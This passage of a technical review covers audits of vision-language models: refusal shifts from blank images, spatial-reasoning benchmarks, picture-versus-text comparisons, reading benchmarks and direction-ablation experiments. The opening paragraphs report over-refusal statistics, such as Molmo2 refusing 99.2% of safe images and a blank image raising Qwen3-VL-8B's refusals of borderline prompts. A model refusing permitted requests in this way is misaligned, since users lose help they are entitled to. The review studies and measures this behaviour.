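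Their safety method, which builds on this correction, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals from 14.2% to 78.5% on unsafe images and from 0.1% to 2.2% on safe ones. The subtraction was essential for Molmo2 8B, which refused 99.2% of safe images without it and 7.3% with it. In one case the method also hurt performance, lowering Qwen3.5-9B's score on a test of questions about images from 50.8% to 38.2%.

If plain-coloured images move a model's internal state towards refusal, a blank image could be enough to make the model refuse a borderline request. That would fit the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, but nobody has shown that it is the cause. The match between the studies is also loose, because the problem was most severe in Gemma 3 4B, while the larger Gemma 3 12B showed only a small blank-image effect. A direct test would be to apply the subtraction to Qwen3-VL-8B and see whether its extra refusals of borderline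 requests disappear.

Comparing a trained model's responses with and without an image shows how it behaves, but can't show which training caused that behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image raised refusals of borderline prompts by 8 points in Qwen2-VL-7B, 1 point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 28 points in Qwen3-VL-8B. Only the last increase was significant, so the behaviour seems to have arrived with the newest of the three. But Alibaba changed several parts of the model and its training between those releases, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible. To find out, an auditor would need to test checkpoints from Qwen3-VL's own training on the same borderline prompts, with and without the blank image.

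## Testing whether visual training changes spatial reasoning

Multimodal training might also improve a model, since learning from millions of photographs could help it work out where things are from a written description. On two benchmarks from 2026, most vision-language models answered written questions about spatial reasoning better than their text-only reference models. A third study found no consistent difference, and the evidence that images caused the improvements is weak.

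An auditor can test whether visual training changes how a model reasons about typed descriptions by giving the same text to two models, one with that training and one without. Testing whether a model reasons better from pictures or from words requires giving one model the same problem as a picture and as text. A model could gain from visual training and still do much worse with pictures than with text because it misreads the pictures.

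### One test item of each kind

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, test reasoning about written descriptions with VRUBench, a set of 19,591 short problems about turning around in a room. People get every problem right. In a typical problem, the model reads that it is facing a lamp. It turns 90 degrees left and sees a clock, turns 180 degrees right and sees a sofa, then turns 90 degrees left again. The model must say what it now sees, which is the lamp, because the last turn brings it back to its starting direction. If the last turn leads to a direction that the text has not described, the correct answer is "unknown".

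*Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares picture and text inputs using SPaRC, a set of path puzzles. Each puzzle is a small grid with a start, an exit and several symbols. The model has to find one continuous line from start to exit that visits no point twice and follows the rules set by the symbols. For example, the line must pass through every dot and separate stones of different colours, and a triangle sets how many sides of its cell the line must touch. The model answers with a list of coordinates, and the puzzle is the same whether the board is presented as a picture or as text.

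### Results on typed descriptions

*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader benchmark called SiT-Bench. The researchers converted images of robot arms, streets, rooms and game scenes into written descriptions with explicit distances and angles. A reasoning model and human reviewers filtered the questions, leaving 3,892, most of them multiple choice. People scored 74.4%, and guessing would give 27.3%.

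Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.10% on SiT-Bench, and its text-only reference model, Qwen3-8B, scored 37.91%. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models scored 45.45% with visual training and 42.57% without it. The table gives the vision-language model's lead over the text-only model, in percentage points, for every Qwen pair in the two studies' main results.

| Pair | SiT-Bench, direct answer | SiT-Bench, after reasoning | VRUBench, direct answer | VRUBench, after reasoning |
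|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | +0.7 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | – | – | +6.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | – | – | −13.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | +2.9 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3, 4B | +4.0 | +1.4 | +14.8 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3, 8B | +4.2 | +0.6 | +18.2 | +11.1 |
| Qwen3, 32B | – | – | +16.9 | +38.6 |

Both papers state that vision-language models consistently do better than text-only models, but in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 pair, the text-only model scored 72.8% on VRUBench and the vision-language model 59.8%. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

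On SiT-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B's lead over Qwen3-8B nearly disappears when the models reason before answering. Reasoning added 7.1 points to Qwen3-8B's score and only 3.6 to Qwen3-VL-8B's. The text-only model could evidently work out many answers that it got wrong when it had to answer at once. InternVL3.5-4B, which has a Qwen3 backbone, scored 5.3 points above Qwen3-4B on direct answers and 3.3 points below it after reasoning. With this many questions, chance could produce a gap of about two points between equally good models, so the smallest leads in the table may be noise.

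The gain also depended on the type of question. Qwen3-VL-8B had a net gain of 163 correct answers on SiT-Bench, and 88 of them came from two of the 17 question types. In one, the model counts objects across several views of a scene, where a mixer in the middle of the north view may be the same one that appears on the left of the east view. In the other, it spots objects that contradict an earlier view. Scores on the navigation and robotics categories rose by less than a point. Visual training may therefore have made the model better at keeping track of which description belongs to which object, a non-spatial skill that spatial problems require.

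VRUBench's scoring could exaggerate differences between models in either direction. If its turns are drawn evenly from the five permitted angles, a model that always answered "unknown" would be right on about 48% of the two-turn problems and 25% of the five-turn problems. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 52.7% and 25.5%, so it may have answered "unknown" to almost every problem. Yang and colleagues found an attention head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that promotes "unknown", and they suggest that alignment training introduced it. Two models could therefore score differently because one answers "unknown" more often. Separate results for the problems whose answer is an object would show whether this explains a difference in scores.

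Yang and colleagues' limit of about 1,000 reasoning tokens could also distort the VRUBench results. Qwen3-32B scored 81.3% on two-turn problems but 39.3% on five-turn problems, 17 points below its score without reasoning. Longer problems take more words to work through, so the model may have run out of tokens. Qwen3-VL-32B stayed near 96% throughout, and more concise reasoning could account for some of its 38.6-point lead.

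### The grid study that found no clear relation

In *Grid Spatial Understanding*, Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) tested four pairs of models on text-only problems about coordinates. In the navigation task, a model either follows directions to a final coordinate or turns a list of coordinates into directions. In the localisation task, it gives an object's position relative to a viewer facing a given way. In the structure task, it describes the shape formed by a list of coloured blocks.

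They found no clear relation between visual training and performance. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen pair shows why:

| Task | Text-only model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Giving directions with fixed axes (% correct) | 58 | 12 |
| Following directions in three dimensions, relative to the traveller (% correct) | 32 | 52 |
| Locating an object relative to the viewer (overlap with correct terms, 0–100) | 34.0 | 68.0 |
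| Naming the shape of a structure (overlap, 0–100) | 42.8 | 55.1 |

The study is too small to contradict SiT-Bench directly. Each task has 100 test items, so two equally good models could easily differ by 14 points by chance, and a real advantage of four points would be too small to detect. But chance can't explain a fall from 58% to 12%, so the results count against the idea that visual training improves spatial reasoning in general.

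Some of the differences also can't be due to visual training. Meta froze the language model in its first Llama vision models, so one of the pairs, Llama 3.1 8B and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 vision model, should answer typed prompts almost identically. Yet on converting compass directions into left and right, the text-only model got 9% correct and the vision model 28%. On naming shapes, they scored 22.7 and 44.4. If Meta's account of the training holds for these releases, something in the test set-up, such as the way each model's software formats a prompt, produced gaps of about 20 points. This accidental control suggests that gaps of that size between the other models may mean little.

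Sidhu and Hockenmaier compare Mistral-7B with Pixtral, but the two models are only loosely matched. Pixtral has 12 billion parameters, so any advantage it shows could come from its size.

Model size alone doesn't explain why the three studies disagree, and the generation of the model seems to matter more. Sidhu and Hockenmaier suggest that a language model may have to be large enough before it can benefit from visual training, and their 32-billion-parameter pair showed some of the largest gains. On VRUBench, however, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got worse while the 7-billion-parameter one improved, and all three sizes of Qwen3 improved by similar amounts when answering directly.

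Differences in prompting and scoring are a better explanation. Sidhu and Hockenmaier gave the models a worked example with full reasoning for the navigation and localisation tasks, and on SiT-Bench the advantage of visual training mostly disappeared when models reasoned. They also gave no credit for a list of directions with one wrong step, whereas SiT-Bench mostly uses multiple choice. Choi and colleagues found that vision-language models often get worse at exact output, which could hide a spatial gain. This probably doesn't fully explain the fall from 58% to 12%, because when Sidhu and Hockenmaier carried out the directions that the models wrote, the vision-language model's directions ended 6.6 units from the target on average, compared with 3.1 for the text-only model's.

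The type of task probably matters as well. SiT-Bench and VRUBench require a model to remember which object appeared in which view, while most of the grid problems involve a few coordinates and some arithmetic. The exception is the structure task, which lists up to 199 blocks. Sidhu and Hockenmaier report that the vision-language model did better on this task in every pair.

### Why released pairs can't isolate the images

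Even a consistent advantage on typed spatial problems wouldn't show that training on images caused it. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen3-VL models were better at school arithmetic than their reference models, and whatever caused that improvement could also have raised scores on spatial problems.

The reasoning modes are another confound for the Qwen3 pairs. Qwen3-8B is a single model with a reasoning mode that users can switch off. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL-8B in two versions, one trained to answer directly and one trained to reason. The direct-answer comparison therefore compares Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off to a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to answer directly. This could explain why the gap on SiT-Bench is so much larger without reasoning than with it.

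SiT-Bench's wording may also favour some models. Guo and colleagues used a Qwen vision-language model to write some of the descriptions and questions, so later Qwen vision-language models could benefit from familiar phrasing. This can't be the only cause of higher scores, since InternVL3.5-8B, from a different developer, beat Qwen3-8B by 5.4 points.

Extra training on spatial images did not improve performance on SiT-Bench. Cosmos-Reason2-8B, which its developers trained for reasoning about the physical world, scored 42.13%, almost exactly the same as the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. If learning from images gave models a better sense of space, this extra training should have helped further. Guo and colleagues suggest that specialised datasets are too narrow, or that training on them damages a model's general command of language.

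### Controlled training in "Seeing to Generalize"

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, avoid some of these problems by training small models themselves. They first compared two released models on a typed task that involved finding facts in a long list. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%. To find out why the scores differed, they built a simpler version of the task and trained a 12-layer language model on it from scratch.

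In this version, the model reads that there is a red circle and a green triangle, then that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B. To say which item is red, it must connect red to the circle and the circle to item A. The researchers trained the model on lists of up to eight objects, where it reached perfect accuracy, and then tested it on longer lists. They continued training with pictures of the shapes instead of typed descriptions, and finally returned to text. All the tests used typed descriptions.

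| Training | Accuracy on lists longer than those in training (%) |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2 |
| Text with meaningless filler tokens | 57.5 |
| Text, then images, then text again | 69.5 |
| The same, with filler tokens at the end | 83.6 |

A picture takes up to 196 positions in the input, so a model trained on pictures gets practice with long inputs. To control for this, Buzeta and colleagues gave the text-only model similar practice by putting 100 filler tokens, which the model could not attend to, between each pair of colour and shape. This produced more than half of the improvement seen in the image-trained model.

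The comparison between 37.2% and 69.5% is also confounded by extra training. According to the paper's appendix, the image-trained models first went through the filler-token training, then trained on a simpler text task, then on the pictures, and finally had two more rounds of training that included text. The text-only model had none of this. The 57.5% model is a fairer baseline, which leaves a gap of 12 points. That gap is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The 83.6% result is further from the baseline, but it also includes the extra text training. The experiment lacks a model that went through the same schedule with more text in place of the pictures.

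The better evidence comes from how the models found their answers. Buzeta and colleagues distinguish two strategies. With a positional strategy, the model uses an item's place in the list, so if red came first, it retrieves the shape that also came first. This works on short lists but breaks down on longer ones, because the model has never had to find, say, the eleventh entry. With a symbolic strategy, the model links "red" to "circle" and searches for that content wherever it appears, so list length matters much less.

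The researchers tested which strategy a model uses by giving it pairs of prompts for which the two strategies predict different answers. They copied the model's internal activity from one prompt into its processing of the other, and checked which strategy's prediction the new answer matched. In the last layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on position, while the image-trained model relied mostly on content. Filler tokens raised accuracy by 20 points, but the model still relied mainly on position. Practice with long inputs therefore didn't cause the change in strategy, though the extra text training still might have.

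Buzeta and colleagues hypothesise that images discourage the positional strategy because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so its place in the input carries no useful information. They leave it to future work to establish which property of images matters. They found a similar shift in released models. The ratio of symbolic to positional signals rose from 1.82 in Qwen3-8B to 2.46 in Qwen3-VL-8B, but only slightly in the two earlier Qwen generations (from 1.38 to 1.50 and from 1.22 to 1.28).

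The task involves retrieval and no spatial reasoning, but it may help explain the results on typed descriptions. Yang and colleagues found that models register each turn on VRUBench almost perfectly but then fail to connect the final direction to the object seen there. A model that got better at this would score higher on VRUBench and on SiT-Bench's counting questions, even if its spatial reasoning had not improved. It would gain little on short coordinate problems, where there is less to connect. This explanation would fit the results on all three benchmarks, but nobody has tested it.

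### Removing a vision-related direction

A change in a score doesn't reveal what a model relies on when it answers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* approaches the subject from inside the model, by removing something associated with vision and checking which typed tasks suffer. The researchers average a model's internal vectors for text, average its vectors for images, and take the difference as a direction v, scaled to length 1. While the model works on a typed problem, they remove each internal vector's component in that direction:

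h′ = h − α (h · v) v

Here h is the original vector, h · v is the size of its component along v, and α sets how much of that component to remove. Setting α to 1 removes all of it.

They removed this direction at one early layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images with a shared vocabulary. Its accuracy fell by 27.6 points on navigation problems, which ask whether a series of typed steps leads back to the start, but rose by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic expressions. None of 101 random directions produced a difference as large as this 33.2-point gap, so Chameleon seems to use this direction when it reasons about typed navigation problems.

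It is harder to establish whether multimodal training put the direction there. The researchers took directions from vision-language models and removed them from text-only models with matching architectures. Removing Chameleon's direction lowered LLaMA-7B's navigation score by only 2.0 points, so they conclude that multimodal training introduced the effect in Chameleon. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch on text and images together, so LLaMA-7B is not its predecessor. Separately trained models have no reason to use the same direction for the same purpose, and the researchers report that these directions don't transfer between model families. LLaMA-7B could depend on a different direction, which this test would miss.

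The Qwen models make a better test, because Alibaba built the vision-language versions from text-only ones. The text-only models already depended on the direction. Removing the Qwen2.5-VL direction from Qwen2.5-7B lowered scores on spatial tasks by 18.5 points more than on control tasks. The gap was about 34 points for Qwen3-8B, compared with 30.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B itself. The researchers argue that multimodal training "amplifies and purifies" something already present, because the removal also lowered the text-only Qwen3-8B's scores by about five points on every task but did not affect the control tasks in Qwen3-VL-8B. They caution that Alibaba has not fully disclosed what data went into Qwen3.

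For Qwen, most of the effect seems to predate the visual training, and it may not be specifically spatial. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the direction hardly affected navigation, and the paper's main statistic for that model comes from questions about the colours of listed objects. In other models, performance on long, non-spatial problems that involve tracking changes partly depended on the same direction. Both findings would fit a general skill at keeping track of what belongs with what, like the one Buzeta and colleagues studied.

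This kind of test shows that a model depends on a direction, but not that the direction improves its reasoning. A model could come to rely on vision-related activity for problems given as text without solving more of them than before.

### The same problem as a picture and as text

SpatialEval, a 2024 benchmark by Wang, Ming and colleagues, was an early attempt to compare pictures with text. It has about 4,600 questions about mazes, grids and photographs, and gives models a description, an image or both. Sidhu and Hockenmaier cite its finding that images add little when a model also has a detailed description. In 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 15.8% of the path puzzles from text and 5.6% from pictures.

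Kaesberg and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 500 path puzzles. They used the plain picture, the typed version and a series of pictures with added labels. Three of the models solved fewer than 4% of the puzzles in every form. The results for the other four, in percentages of puzzles solved, were:

| Model | Plain picture | Start and exit marked | Also with labelled axes | Coordinates in every cell | Coordinates, and words for symbols | Typed text |
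|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 14.4 | 32.6 | 45.8 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 8.2 | 23.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 16.6 |
| GLM 4.6V | 1.0 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 12.8 | 10.6 | 8.4 |

All four models scored much higher with typed text than with the plain picture, and higher still with the best labelled picture. Marking the start and exit more than doubled the largest model's score, so much of its trouble lay in finding where the route should begin and end. An auditor who compared only the plain picture with the text might wrongly conclude that these models can't plan a route visually.

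The typed version breaks a two-dimensional board into lines of text, which may make some relations harder to detect, so it isn't a neutral baseline. This could be why the model did better with the labelled pictures. The labels also make the task easier, because when every cell contains its coordinates and every symbol is a word, the model is partly reading text off the picture.

Small changes to a picture can also make models perform worse. When Kaesberg and colleagues added grid lines and left a blank margin where the axis labels would go, Qwen 3.5 397B's score fell from 14.4% to 4.4%. Across the three strongest models, between 17% and 46% of predicted start and exit points were then off by one cell, apparently because the models counted the margin as part of the board. With the labels printed in the margin, only 4% to 5% were off by one.

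### Which results separate perception from reasoning

Kaesberg and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled pictures alone don't separate perception from reasoning, because each step adds several kinds of help at once. Two of their other measurements come closer to separating them.

To measure perception directly, they asked the models to copy the board into a table of symbols without solving the puzzle. On the plain picture, Qwen 3.5 397B correctly identified the start 69% of the time, the exit 48% and gaps in the path 21%. It usually mistook the gaps for ordinary stretches of path, an error that would lead it to draw a line through them however well it planned. With words in place of symbols, it identified all three every time.

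Across models and formats, the share of boards copied perfectly had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of puzzles solved. This doesn't prove that better perception caused the better solutions, since a stronger model is likely to be better at both. A more convincing check would be to count how many puzzles each model solved among the boards it copied perfectly.

The researchers also checked whether each answer was a legal line, meaning one that runs from start to exit in single steps, never revisits a point and stays off the cells that hold symbols. A line can be legal and still break the rules that the symbols set. Averaged over all seven models:

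| Format | Correct start and exit (%) | Legal line (%) | Puzzle solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain picture | 11.8 | 8.9 | 3.7 |
| Coordinates, and words for symbols | about 90 | about 48 | 18.0 |
| Typed text | 97.2 | 46.7 | 14.8 |

With the plain picture, most answers failed because they started or ended in the wrong place, which is largely a perception problem. With typed text there is no picture to misread, yet about a third of all answers were legal lines that broke one of the puzzle's rules, which is a reasoning failure. People solve 98% of these puzzles, while even the best model solves only 38.0% of the typed versions, and better vision wouldn't close that gap.

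Perception also limits what a model can learn from practice. Kaesberg and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen3-VL models on 500 other puzzles. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 10.0% to 12.8% with typed puzzles, from 1.2% to 5.8% with fully labelled pictures, and only from 0.2% to 0.4% with plain pictures. If a model can hardly read the images it trains on, it may learn little about space from them. Each model took the final test only in the format it had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice with pictures changed how a model handled typed puzzles.

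## Testing text recognition and its effect on other behaviour

A text-only language model can't take a picture as input, so an auditor has no reading score from before multimodal training to compare with the vision-language model's. Most studies instead give one model the same question twice, once as typed text and once as a picture. Models usually do somewhat worse with the picture, but misreading explains only part of the difference, because some models can copy out a problem correctly and still fail to solve it. There is weaker evidence that other visual skills, such as locating shapes, depend on reading.

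### Substitutes for the missing baseline

A model's score on typed text can serve as a ceiling for its score on the same text shown as a picture. A model that read the picture perfectly, and treated the words like typed text, would score the same on both, so any shortfall comes from showing the text as a picture. The ceiling is rough because some models score higher with pictures.

Comparing a model with an earlier multimodal checkpoint shows whether later training improved or damaged its ability to read text in images. This comparison can't measure the effect of the first image training, because the model couldn't read images before then.

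An auditor with access to the weights can also disrupt the internal signals that a model uses for reading and check which other tasks it then performs worse on. This shows which tasks depend on reading in the finished model, but not whether multimodal training created the dependence.

### What reading benchmarks measure

OCRBench (OCR stands for optical character recognition) has 1,000 questions covering five kinds of reading task. Fu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) report in *OCRBench v2* that Qwen2.5-VL had already scored 88.8% on it, which left little room to tell strong models apart. Their new benchmark has 10,000 questions and 23 tasks, grouped into eight abilities that range from recognising text to calculating and reasoning with it. They also keep another 1,500 labelled images private so that developers can't train on them.

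The scores for separate abilities are more useful than the average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 46.7 out of 100 on the English questions, but it scored 68.8 for recognising text, 38.2 for calculation and 1.2 for "spotting", which requires the model to give both the words and their coordinates. GPT-4o scored 61.2 for recognition and 0 for spotting. Both models are old now, but their results show that a model can read words without being able to report exactly where they are.

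A wrong answer can come from misreading or from bad reasoning. Suppose a picture of a bill lists items at £18 and £24, and the question asks for the total. A model that misreads £24 as £21 will answer £39, while one that reads both prices correctly but adds them badly might answer £32. The benchmark marks both answers wrong, so finding the cause requires a separate request to copy out the bill.

When copying text from an image, models sometimes write words that would be likely in the scene instead of the words that are there. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) points out that comparing a transcript with the correct text can't distinguish this error from an ordinary misreading. To detect it, an auditor has to keep the text the same and change the scene around it.

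### Showing typed questions as pictures

In *ReadBench*, Clavié and Brand (2025) took items from five text benchmarks and turned part of each into images of A4 pages, leaving the question as text. All nine models they tested did worse overall with images, and the losses were generally larger on longer material. The table gives the change in score for five of the models.

| Model | One page (%) | Two or three pages (%) | Eight or more pages (%) |
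|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.4 | −30.6 | −20.7 |
| GPT-4o | −1.5 | −8.6 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.0 | −11.5 | −5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −2.9 | −1.7 | −12.3 |
| Pixtral 12B | −5.8 | −4.1 | −17.4 |

These columns differ in how much of the problem is in the images, as well as in length. On the short multiple-choice tests, Clavié and Brand turned only the answer options into images, so the models had little text to read from them. On BABILong, which asks about facts scattered through a passage, they turned the whole passage into images. GPT-4o's score fell by 7.9% on one-page BABILong passages but rose by 0.2% on the easiest multiple-choice test. Much of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from how much of the problem is in the images.

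They also found that any two models shared only 20% to 35% of the questions whose outcome changed between text and images, and they conclude that the difficulties are specific to each model. Random variation would also produce a low overlap, so testing this conclusion requires comparing two runs on the typed version.

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, tried to remove misreading from the comparison. They gave 15 models each question as typed text, as a picture and as a mixture of the two. Each model also had to transcribe the picture, and the main analysis kept only the questions whose letters and digits it had copied perfectly. Even then, the most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, gave the same answer in all three forms only 90.7% of the time. The least consistent did so 6.6% of the time.

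This is good evidence that misreading doesn't explain the whole gap, although a model that copies text correctly when asked to might still misread it while solving a problem. The consistency score also partly measures ability. On a set of simultaneous equations, Phi-3.5 solved about 1% in any form and never gave the same answer all three times, probably because nearly all its answers were wrong.

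van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models are inherently better with typed text. Their equations, which they wrote for the study so that no model could have seen them before, give a more mixed result. Six of the 15 models solved more from pictures than from typed text. InternVL3-2B rose from 14.0% to 33.3%, while Gemma-3-4B fell from 75.2% to 57.4%.

### Font, resolution and input length

Studies disagree about whether the appearance of the text matters. Clavié and Brand tested Gemini 2.0 Flash at resolutions from 72 to 300 pixels per inch and found little difference. Van Sprang and colleagues tested resolutions as low as 50 dots per inch. At that resolution, Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 57.4% of the pictures perfectly, compared with 94.3% at 200, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was almost unaffected. The two results are compatible if resolution matters only below a threshold that differs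 between models.

Van Sprang and colleagues found differences of less than 2% between fonts for most models. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of font could change accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, with a handwriting font reducing it the most. The results may differ partly because van Sprang and colleagues analysed only correctly transcribed questions. This excludes any question that a font made unreadable, and so misses the main way a font could reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues' refusal tests included handwritten-style pictures, so the choice of font could affect their results too.

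Pictures usually add tokens, and a longer input alone might make a model worse. *TokenSwap* (2026) tests this with text questions in which pictures replace some of the words. Replacing one word lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, and replacing more lowered it by around 20. When the researchers restored the words and added pure white images of the same size, accuracy stayed within a point of the text-only score, so the extra length doesn't explain the loss.

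### Models that read a problem but don't work it out

Sun and colleagues separated reading from reasoning by running some models in two passes. Each model first transcribed the picture, then received its own transcript as a typed problem. The table shows results on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

| Model | Typed (%) | Picture (%) | Two passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
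| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Pixtral 12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |

Qwen3-VL-8B could read the problems in the pictures, because it solved nearly all of them from its own transcripts. Across the tests, its answers averaged 618 characters for typed questions and 32 for pictures, which suggests that it went wrong on pictures because it usually answered without working the problem out.

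The researchers also classified 4,195 errors. Calculation mistakes made up 16.7% of the errors with pictures and 11.1% with typed text, while the shares due to missing knowledge or faulty logic hardly changed. They conclude that pictures suppress reasoning and leave knowledge and logic intact. This fits the shorter answers, but the shares don't show how often each kind of error occurred. If a model makes three times as many errors with pictures and the share of logical errors stays the same, it also makes three times as many logical errors.

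Pixtral solved only 3.8% of the original typed problems but 55.1% of its own transcripts in the second pass, which were also typed. Something about the prompt or the scoring must have lowered its typed baseline. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score also depended heavily on the set-up. It solved 94.9% when the instruction and the problem were both in the picture, and 4.5% when the instruction was typed.

van Sprang and colleagues asked every model to reason step by step, and their gaps on a variant of GSM8K were much smaller. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 84.4% from typed text and 82.1% from pictures, while in Sun and colleagues' test it solved 19.5% and 24.8% of the original problems. An audit that doesn't ask for reasoning in both conditions may be measuring when a model chooses to reason.

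To test their explanation, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on its own correct solutions to typed problems, pairing each solution with a picture of the problem. They froze the image encoder and trained only the backbone, using LoRA. The score on pictures rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, while the typed score stayed at about 94%, so better arithmetic can't explain the gain. This comparison of two multimodal checkpoints shows that training can remove most of the gap between typed and pictured problems without changing the image encoder.

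Training only the encoder also raised the score, to 85.3%, so changing the vectors that the backbone receives can evidently restore reasoning. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues found that changing them with a new projector could suppress it.

Models can also score higher with images than with typed text. On questions about scientific articles, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.3% with typed text and 70.8% when everything was in images of the original pages. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the many real documents in the models' training data. However, the images included only the relevant pages. If the typed version contained more of the article, the model may have done better with images because it had less to search.

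### The filled-squares experiment

In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) tested whether models locate things better when those things are text. He made fifteen 15-by-15 grids, with 10.7% to 41.8% of the cells filled. In one version of each grid, a hash sign marked each filled cell and a full stop marked each empty one. In the other, filled cells were black squares and empty cells were white, with no gridlines. Both versions were image files, so the models had to use vision for both.

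He gave the grids to Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking in batches of five, and told them to transcribe each grid without using code. The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of cells marked as filled that really were) with recall (the share of filled cells that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

He then tried two more versions on three of the grids. One used the Unicode characters for black and white squares, and the other used drawn squares with a 1 or a 0 inside.

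| Model | Hash signs and full stops, F1 (%) | Plain squares, F1 (%) | Gap (points) | Square characters, three grids (%) | Squares with digits, three grids (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 53.8 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 | 44.8 | 73.7 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 76.6 | 85.7 |

On plain squares, all three models scored lower overall than a model that marked every cell as filled, which would have an F1 of about 42% because about 27% of all the cells were filled. The main exception is Gemini on the five emptiest grids, where its F1 averaged 68.0%. On the fuller grids, it produced repeated L-shapes unrelated to the picture.

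Levental suggests that the models behave as if they locate things by recognising text, and have only a rough sense of where other shapes are. A simpler explanation is that the squares are harder to count. With characters, every empty cell contains a visible dot, so a model can count along the row. With plain squares, it has to estimate how many cells fit in a blank space, and neighbouring black squares merge into one block. One slip can shift the rest of a row, and most of the shifted cells then count as errors in the F1 score. ChatGPT often wrote rows of 16 or 17 characters, which suggests it was miscounting.

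The extra versions don't show which explanation is right. Square characters and digits also put something visible in every cell, so both explanations predict that they would help. Levental states that the digits made ChatGPT worse, but it scored 51.1% with digits and 39.2% with plain squares. The digits seem to have helped ChatGPT less than they helped the other models.

His best evidence against the simpler explanation is a test with gridlines, which show where every cell begins and ends. They raised Claude's F1 only from 29.6% to 32.6%, so merged squares and blank spaces can't be its whole problem. He didn't try gridlines on the other two models. Reduced image quality is also an unlikely cause, since shrinking a picture should damage small characters more than large squares.

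The missing control is a grid with a meaningless shape in every cell, matching the characters in size and spacing. Levental leaves testing drawn circles and stars to future work. If models located such shapes as well as they locate hash signs, text recognition would not explain the gap.

Levental also ran each condition only once, except with Gemini, which he ran twice and reported the better result. He used the companies' public websites, which may alter uploaded images. Chance is unlikely to produce gaps of 34 to 54 points in three models, but it could easily affect the comparisons on three grids. The experiment shows that these models transcribed grids of characters far better than grids of squares, but not that they depend on text recognition to locate things.

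### Removing the signals for written text

A more direct way to test for dependence is to stop a model from reading and see what else it can no longer do. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, did this with five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They took photographs containing signs, labels and screens, and made a copy of each with the text painted out. They ran both versions through a model and subtracted the internal vectors at each layer:

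Δh = h(original) − h(text painted out)

They used principal component analysis on the differences from 315 such pairs to find the directions of greatest variation. In a middle layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation. They then removed the top few directions while the model answered questions, just as the experiment on Chameleon-7B removed a single vision-related direction.

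As a control, random patches that contained no text were painted out. The strongest direction then accounted for only 12.3% of the variation, and removing the directions found this way lowered reading accuracy by 0.1 points. The main directions therefore relate to text and aren't a side effect of editing the photographs. MMDiff, a method for comparing features before and after multimodal training, also finds features linked to reading.

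The effect on other tasks depended on the model and the layer. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Model and layers | Reading | Counting objects | Spatial questions | General questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, layers 17–19 | −56.2 | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, layer 2 | −68.0 | −9.7 | −44.2 | −22.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, layers 19–22 | −73.2 | −0.5 | −3.7 | +1.0 |

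In Phi-4, removing three directions at layer 8 raised counting accuracy by 4.3 points but lowered spatial accuracy by about 13. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the removal that had worked well in the 4-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy on general questions by 14 points.

Steinberg and Gal attribute these differences to architecture. Qwen3-VL adds image information at several early layers, and they propose that this delays reading until the middle of the network, where it is separate from other visual processing. InternVL and Phi-4 receive all the image information at the start. They argue that in InternVL this ties reading so closely to general vision that removing one damages the other.

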